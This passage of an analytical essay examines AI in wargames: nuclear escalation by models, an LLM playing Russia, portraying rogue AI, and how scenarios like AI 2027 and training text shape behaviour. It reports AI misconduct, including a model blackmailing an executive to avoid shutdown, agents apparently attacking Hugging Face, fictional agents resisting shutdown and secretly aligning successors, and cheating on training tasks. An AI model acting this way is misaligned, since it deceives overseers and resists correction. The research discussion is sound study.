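Models may escalate because of the text they learn from. In an earlier essay for the same publication, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued that this text contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about how to calm a crisis. The reply proposes that the objectives matter more. Its researchers had also let the models describe moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, as Payne's did, and they say they do not know which change mattered. A menu could encourage escalation by offering nuclear strikes to a player who would not have thought of them. Payne's territorial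 scoring may also have contributed.

Payne also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Emery similarly thought that the Cold War Game was so abstract that its players did not feel how serious their decisions were. But lack of fear cannot be a sufficient cause, because the models that avoided war over the border presumably felt no more fear than Payne's did.

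An experiment could separate the explanations by using one border dispute and changing one feature at a time.

| Possible cause | What the organisers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Tell Red to settle the dispute on its terms, or give it no objective | The instruction raises nuclear use with or without a menu |
| Menu | Offer Payne's 30 actions, or let models write their own moves | The menu raises nuclear use even when Red has no objective |
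| Scoring | Award territory for escalating further, or leave outcomes to a referee | The award raises nuclear use under either kind of objective |
| Training text | Train copies of one model on extra text about coercion, negotiation or an unrelated subject | The copy trained on coercion uses nuclear weapons most often |

The changes in the first three rows can be combined in eight ways. With 50 runs of each combination, the effect of each change would be tested by comparing 200 runs that include it with 200 that don't, and a gap of 15 percentage points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Those 400 runs are feasible, since language models can play hundreds of games in hours, according to War on the Rocks. Someone who doesn't know which version a model played should decide whether each move counts as nuclear use and record threats separately.

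The training test needs an open-weight model, because the organisers have to alter it. It may well show that the objective and the training text work together to cause nuclear use. Settling a border dispute on one's own terms does not require nuclear weapons, since a government could offer money or a trade agreement instead. If the instruction to do so raises nuclear use much more in the copy trained on coercion, the model is pressing because of its objective and using a method it learned from the training text.

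Even a clear result would describe only models. Every run of a model shares its biases, so the researchers want to check models against something outside them. The natural check would be to have officials play some of the same versions of the game. If a menu made officials escalate too, designers would learn something about menus that applies to both human and automated players.

### A Russia that never lost its temper

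ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO officers in an Arctic crisis game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025 and reported on in June 2026. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort, and NATO has to decide whether this is commerce or a military encroachment. The officers had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority, and a referee checked the AI's moves only for obvious mistakes.

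In their instructions to the AI, the organisers weighted Russian institutions differently, giving Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight. The organisers also penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The officers disagreed about whether to keep pressing or hold back to avoid losing the public argument.

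The exercise gave the officers useful practice in finding a common position while a rival tried to divide them, which is a real problem for alliances. It did not depend on the AI predicting Russia correctly. The officers also had to catch the AI's errors. The AI cited an international convention as the legal basis for a "safety zone", and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell there.

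The game was much less useful for learning what Russia would do. Outside specialists on Russia found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, used private contacts between leaders, or overreacted to an insult. An officer who had played only this game might expect a crisis with Moscow to escalate gradually.

The AI's restraint is also poor evidence of how language models generally behave. George Mason's organisers penalised escalation, and the AI played a cautious Russia. Models launched nuclear strikes in Payne's games, which rewarded escalation. The models and scenarios also differed, but the contrast fits the view that instructions and rules greatly affect how models play.

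George Mason University suggests giving future versions a profile of the leader, including his tolerance for risk and what would provoke him. RAND did something close to this with its Ivans. It built several of them, and doing the same would help here too. Officers could play against a cautious Russia and a reckless one in separate games, and look for responses that worked tolerably against both. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) also want AI to help players consider the different ways an adversary might see or misunderstand a crisis.

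The organisers relied on the judgement of the officers and four outside specialists, who knew that an AI was playing. A fairer test would have Russia experts play the same crisis and then ask other experts to rate both sets of moves without knowing which were the AI's. The officers also complained that the AI gave too little explanation for its moves. Hiding those reasons during play is realistic, but players need them at the debriefing. A human player can answer questions then, and so can a language model, though War on the Rocks warns that models may misreport their reasoning.

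### Who should play a rogue AI

A rogue AI is harder to portray than a country like Russia. Specialists can compare a simulated Russia with the real one, but there are few real cases of rogue AI, and the AI in the scenario may be more capable than anyone writing or playing it. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* asks how anyone can simulate something "smarter than you are".

A script avoids the problem by giving results without explaining the method. Robot Insurgency could state that the agents had taken over factories even if its author did not know how they would do it. A script can therefore test whether officials know whom to call and who can order a shutdown, but not whether the shutdown would work. An organiser can make a script less rigid by preparing several versions of the second turn, including one in which isolating the right data centre early contains the agents.

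A person playing the AI can respond to what officials do and exploit an order they forgot to give. This restores the separate decision centre that Schelling thought a game required. The player should know how computer networks fail, or the referees will have to keep correcting impossible attacks. People are likely to give the AI human motives, such as revenge or a wish for power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so mainly to find out how a scoring program worked, an aim that few people playing a villain would choose. One person also cannot act like hundreds of agents working at once.

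A language model can do that more easily, because organisers can run many copies and let them exchange messages. It may find moves that nobody expected, and it is more like the AI it portrays than any person is. But a model told to play a rogue AI may copy behaviour from fiction, and safety training may make it refuse or hold back. Its conduct in the role is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it escaped control. It also cannot show what a much more capable successor would do. Organisers should have it describe its attacks instead of carrying them out on real computers.

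For most exercises with officials, a person assisted by models seems the best choice to play the AI. Panda and Reddie propose teams in which people make the strategic decisions and machines turn them into game moves. In an AI crisis game, an engineer could choose the AI's general course, models could work out what hundreds of copies would do, and the referees could reject anything technically impossible. A script would be better for a study of how often officials fail to warn another government, because every group would face the same attack.

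The organisers should write down the AI's aim before the game and keep it from the officials, whoever plays the AI. George Mason University recommends a stated objective for its simulated Russia so that evaluators can judge whether the moves served it. In a game with a rogue AI, the officials could also write down at the end of each turn what they think its aim is. The aim might be to avoid being switched off in one game and to finish a harmless task whatever the consequences in another. Comparing the officials' guesses with the actual aim would show whether they had learned to infer it from the AI's behaviour or had assumed the same aim every time.

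## How exercises change the conduct of the people they portray

Ministers, foreign governments and AI companies can find out how a crisis exercise portrayed them and act differently afterwards. If they do, the exercise may make the crisis it describes more or less likely.

A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it makes it come true, and self-defeating if their belief makes it fail. In the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction, published by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1948, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. For a self-defeating one, suppose the organisers of the invented AI crisis game report that officials forget to warn the foreign government. If a real committee responds by putting that government's telephone number in its playbook, it may remember to call.

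Both kinds of effect are hard to recognise afterwards. If nobody forgets to call, the report may have worked, or it may have been wrong about officials. If governments race to build AI after reading a story about a race, the story may have influenced them, or it may have correctly predicted what they would have done anyway.

### Routes from an exercise to a decision

A game influences conduct most directly when the player holds the office being portrayed, as Caspar Weinberger did in Proud Prophet. An adviser who has played can take the lesson to someone more senior, but may not want to. McGeorge Bundy played in a Sigma game and saw the president regularly, but he did not believe the results.

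A published report reaches far more people than the game did, but its readers did not watch the referees at work and may not notice which findings the designers built in. A foreign government may see only the outward signs of an exercise, such as unusual radio traffic, and have to guess what they mean.

A company may recognise itself in a scenario even under an invented name. It can respond by changing how it builds AI or what it tells the public. Companies also play themselves. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), people from those three companies, Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part in the American government's first exercise on AI security incidents. The organisers did not disclose what incident they had simulated, so outsiders cannot compare what the companies did during the exercise with what they did later.

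### AI 2027 and its readers

The best-known AI scenario to come partly out of such games is *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first among forecasters on a RAND leaderboard, published it with three co-authors in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down, builds a safer successor and stays ahead of China.

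The authors ran about 25 wargames while preparing the scenario and have continued to run them since. Players take the parts of governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. The games helped the authors see how people might react to one another, but they also limited what the authors considered. When a reader suggested strategies missing from the scenario, one author replied that players had never tried them, and conceded that the players might have lacked imagination.

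Games played since *AI 2027* was published also provide less independent evidence. Players who have read it know how Agent-4 behaves and when China steals the model, so if they repeat the plot, they may be remembering it rather than reaching it on their own.

The title could also mislead readers. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the story has AGI arriving around their most likely date, and that their median date is somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 43% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median is 2029. An official who remembers only the title may expect AGI much sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland do.

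The authors invited other people to write alternative scenarios, which is a partial remedy. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, changes two assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Readers can compare the two stories to see how much depends on those assumptions.

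The most senior known reader is Vice President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI. Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025) reports that Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause if the United States did. He named no decision that the scenario had changed.

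Some people in AI companies later called for restraint. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *AI 2027* has a similar message, but Pachocki wrote this less than two months after OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so an executive who had never heard of the scenario could have reached the same view.

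### Whether a race scenario encourages racing

Critics fear that race scenarios encourage the behaviour they describe. A government that reads that its rival will race may decide it has to race too. In *AI 2027*, even the better ending leaves the United States ahead, so a reader could conclude that the country should slow down briefly and then win.

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that they themselves "emphatically are not doing this". They hope the events they describe never happen. The ending in which racing kills almost everyone supports their stated intent, but it does not show how readers will act.

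A reader can conclude from the story that rivals will race, which favors racing, and that racing is dangerous, which favors restraint. Suppose an official scores racing alone at 100, restraint by both sides at 80, racing by both at 60, and holding back while the rival races at 30. If anyone races, there is some chance of a disaster, which scores 0.

| What the official believes | Chance the rival races | Chance that racing ends in disaster | Expected score from racing | Expected score from restraint |
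|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 40% | 40% | 50 | 55 |
| After accepting only that the rival will race | 70% | 40% | 43 | 37 |
| After accepting only that racing is dangerous | 40% | 60% | 34 | 53 |
| After accepting both | 70% | 60% | 29 | 32 |

The official prefers restraint before reading, switches to racing after accepting only the message about the rival, and returns to restraint after accepting both messages. With different scores, the official might still race after accepting both. Vance's answer emphasised the rival, but he may have held that view before he read anything by Kokotajlo.

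RAND's Two Moonshots exercise opens with intelligence reports that China has decided to race for AGI. Some participants wanted to speed up American companies, while others would have given up part of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning several hundred policy staff to read *AI 2027* with only the racing ending, with only the slower ending, or not at all. Everyone would estimate the chance that China will race and the chance of disaster, and say whether they would support a pause. If reading it raised the first estimate much more than the second and lowered support for a pause, the critics would have a strong case.

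### An exercise that an adversary could misread

For five days in November 1983, NATO headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. They had held similar exercises in earlier years, but that autumn was tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September and American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet intelligence had been looking since 1981 for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and such preparations might look much like an exercise.

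Some evidence suggests that the exercise alarmed Moscow. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that headquarters had sent its foreign stations an urgent message wrongly reporting an alert at American bases. Soviet commanders also put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher readiness. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board reviewed what the government knew and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without meaning to.

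In 1984, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had been second in command of the Soviet General Staff, later said that he did not remember the Able Archer exercise. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, from Warsaw Pact records, that the war scare is largely a myth. He found that Eastern intelligence services knew the exercise well and that there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected it to turn into an attack.

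The higher readiness of the aircraft does not show which of these accounts is right. A commander who thinks an attack very unlikely may still prepare for one, because an exercise would be good cover for it. The alert is good evidence that NATO's exercise changed what Soviet forces did, but weak evidence that the leadership was afraid. Many Soviet military and intelligence files remain closed, and evidence in them could also change Miles's case.

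The Able Archer exercise may have influenced the United States indirectly. President Reagan wrote in his diary in November 1983 that the Soviet leaders seemed genuinely afraid of an attack, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. But that autumn he had also watched a television film about nuclear war and received a briefing on the American war plan, so it is difficult to give the exercise much of the credit for his change in tone.

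RAND's AI exercises involve no troop movements or launch messages, so they are far less likely to cause this kind of alarm. But their published reports could still mislead a foreign reader. Many participants in Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system, and an analyst in Beijing might take this as a sign of American intentions. RAND can reduce the risk by stating how few of the participants held office. A live exercise in shutting down data centres would need more care, and its organisers should notify other governments beforehand.

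### Companies that rehearse the aftermath

AI companies have started to hold exercises of their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

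An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson did not confirm that the exercises deal with a political revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not describe how the sessions run, so some may be ordinary planning meetings.

According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI after a disaster. They expect obstacles to a shutdown, because the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download capable open-weight models. The companies' main response is to educate members of Congress. They know regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

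Preparing a law before a crisis can be sensible. British officials drafted a pandemic bill after Exercise Cygnus, and the government adapted it in 2020. A law about AI written in a hurry could be badly designed. For example, a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both American parties and some companies, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. It would help to work out beforehand which systems a switch should cover.

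But the British officials had no product to protect, and legislators in a hurry may adopt whatever draft is ready. AI companies already strongly influence how Congress understands the technology. Defense One reported that before the House's Taiwan game in July 2026, Representative McCaul told the players that his committee had received extensive briefings on AI capabilities, Anthropic's in particular. If only the companies prepare, the law that follows a disaster may reflect their view of who should be responsible for it.

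A public scenario, the AI Futures Project's story about competing AIs, describes a similar moment from outside the companies. An AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. Protests follow, and Congress passes a bill requiring companies to hand over advanced models for government testing. The legislators already have a text because they have been debating the bill for a long time.

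Rehearsing the aftermath could also make the disaster less likely. An executive who has practised explaining a blackout to Congress may decide to pay for better containment. Outsiders would have more reason to believe that exercises have this effect if a company published the changes it made to its products and testing after each one. If the only results are talking points and draft bills, the exercise has mainly prepared the company to defend itself.

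### Scenarios as training text

AI systems are characters in these scenarios too, and developers train language models on internet text that includes them. Some researchers fear that a model trained on many descriptions of AI deceiving its makers will become more likely to deceive its own. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

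In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

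The researchers then gave each version 4,174 situations, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. They based one situation on a passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The model has to choose between making its own successor loyal to the developers and making it secretly loyal to the model's values.

| Text used in training | Misaligned choices in situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices in other situations |
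|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of good behaviour help is much stronger than the evidence that stories of bad behaviour do harm. Even with an average of almost 2,800 documents per question, the documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points, from 45% to 51%, and only in situations the documents had covered. Each question had two answers, so a model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time. The increase could therefore mean that the model became less able to tell the answers apart, rather than more inclined to misbehave.

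Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect. But the filter took out over 9% of the original text, including neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the effect may not have come from removing warnings about AI.

Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did this with all four versions, and some of the differences remained. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one with added stories of good behaviour. Even the version trained on stories of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one after this further training. But the bad examples did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them only late in the original training.

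The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and could not carry out long tasks on a computer. The test measured which of two actions they picked, not what they would do with real tools. The researchers could afford only one full training run for each version, so any difference between versions may be partly due to chance. The added stories of good behaviour also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

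One scenario also contains far less text than the added documents combined. Even a thousand copies of a 50,000-word story would total about 67 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly 1% of the text about badly behaved AI in this experiment. Tice and colleagues leave open whether larger models need proportionally more text to be affected, so this comparison is reassuring but not conclusive.

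Anthropic has found a similar benefit from good examples in a more capable model. In an earlier test, its model Claude had access to a fictional company's email and sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on stories of admirable AI and documents about Claude's intended principles reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, stories not specifically about blackmail also reduced misbehaviour.

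The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) stated this more firmly than the researchers had. They wrote that Claude had "most likely" picked up its expectations about AI from science fiction, and largely blamed a gap in their safety training, which had included almost no tasks where the model used tools. They did not train a version of Claude without science fiction, so they could not show that the stories were the cause.

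Good examples do not prevent every problem either. Training a model on one narrow kind of unsafe behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly, and Tice and colleagues found that their added documents did not stop this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a more successful approach by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model had learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. They eliminated this other misbehaviour with documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad.

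Scenario writers still have little reason to stop publishing warnings. If they stopped, officials would lose the warnings, and models would still learn from decades of films and novels about dangerous machines. Developers can filter their own training data or add better examples. Writers could help by including stories like those in many of the successful documents, in which an AI sees an advantage in deceiving people and decides against it.

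### Who chooses the scenarios and who pays

An organisation can influence officials just by choosing which crisis they rehearse. If a committee uses its one free afternoon to rehearse a crisis involving runaway AI agents, it has no time to rehearse one involving job losses or a company that hides an accident. The choice affects what officials worry about even if the organisers report every comment accurately.

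In its synthesis of 26 AGI game sessions on loss of control, RAND says it funded the work with income from its operations and gifts from supporters. The gifts came from, or on the recommendation of, DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving. RAND also says that it initiated the work independently, that donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and that all its research reports undergo peer review.

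Several of these funders also support other work on catastrophic risks from AI, and at least two are connected, since Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) advises Good Ventures on its grants. This does not suggest that anyone altered a finding. A donor who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger can fund researchers who already agree and let them work with complete independence. RAND's statement covers the findings, but donors are more likely to influence how many exercises on a subject take place.

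Other sponsors have their own interests. The UK AI Security Institute, which exists to study the risks of advanced AI, helped develop the exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran for European officials. AI companies choose the scenarios for their private sessions, and a company may prefer a crisis caused by criminals to one caused by its own negligence. Philanthropists can fund games in which a company is at fault, which few companies would pay for themselves.

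RAND's 1996 report on the network-attack exercises described the four scenarios its researchers had considered and explained why they chose the one about Iran. As a similar safeguard, RAND could now publish the AI scenarios it rejected, with its reasons. It could also ask organisations that doubt the danger of AGI, or care more about jobs or surveillance, to propose some of the crises, and then choose among the proposals at random.

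### Evidence that would establish influence

A stronger case that an exercise changed someone's conduct needs a record of what the person intended beforehand, a later decision that differed from it, and evidence linking that decision to the exercise. Players often say that an exercise changed their minds, but their word isn't enough because people misremember their reasons. Organisers often point to a later policy that resembles their advice, which isn't enough either, because several advisers may have recommended the same policy.

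| Who may have changed course | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An office-holder who played | Memories recorded decades later | Sealed answers written before play, compared with a later order |
| An adviser who played | A senior job or a place at the right meeting | A memo that uses the game's result to argue for a different option |
| A reader of the report | A policy that resembles the recommendations | Drafts that changed after the report arrived, with a note giving the reason |
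| A foreign government | A higher military alert | That government's own records of how it understood the exercise |
| An AI company | A statement about taking safety seriously | A dated change to a product, budget or launch that staff trace to the exercise |
| An AI model | Behaviour that resembles a published story | Copies trained with and without the story that then behave differently |

Organisers can get better evidence of how an exercise affects its players than of how it affects most of the other people it portrays, because they control who plays. Suppose 200 legislative staff apply for 100 places in an AI crisis exercise, and the organisers allocate the places by lot. Six months later, somebody who doesn't know who played checks which of the 200 have arranged an emergency contact at an AI company. If 25 of the players and 10 of the non-players have done so, a gap at least that large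 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the exercise had no effect.

Some players would probably tell colleagues who had lost the lottery what they had learned. Those colleagues might then arrange contacts of their own, which would narrow the gap between the two groups and make the exercise look less influential than it was. The organisers could reduce this by allocating places to whole offices instead of individuals, but they would then need many more offices to detect the same effect.
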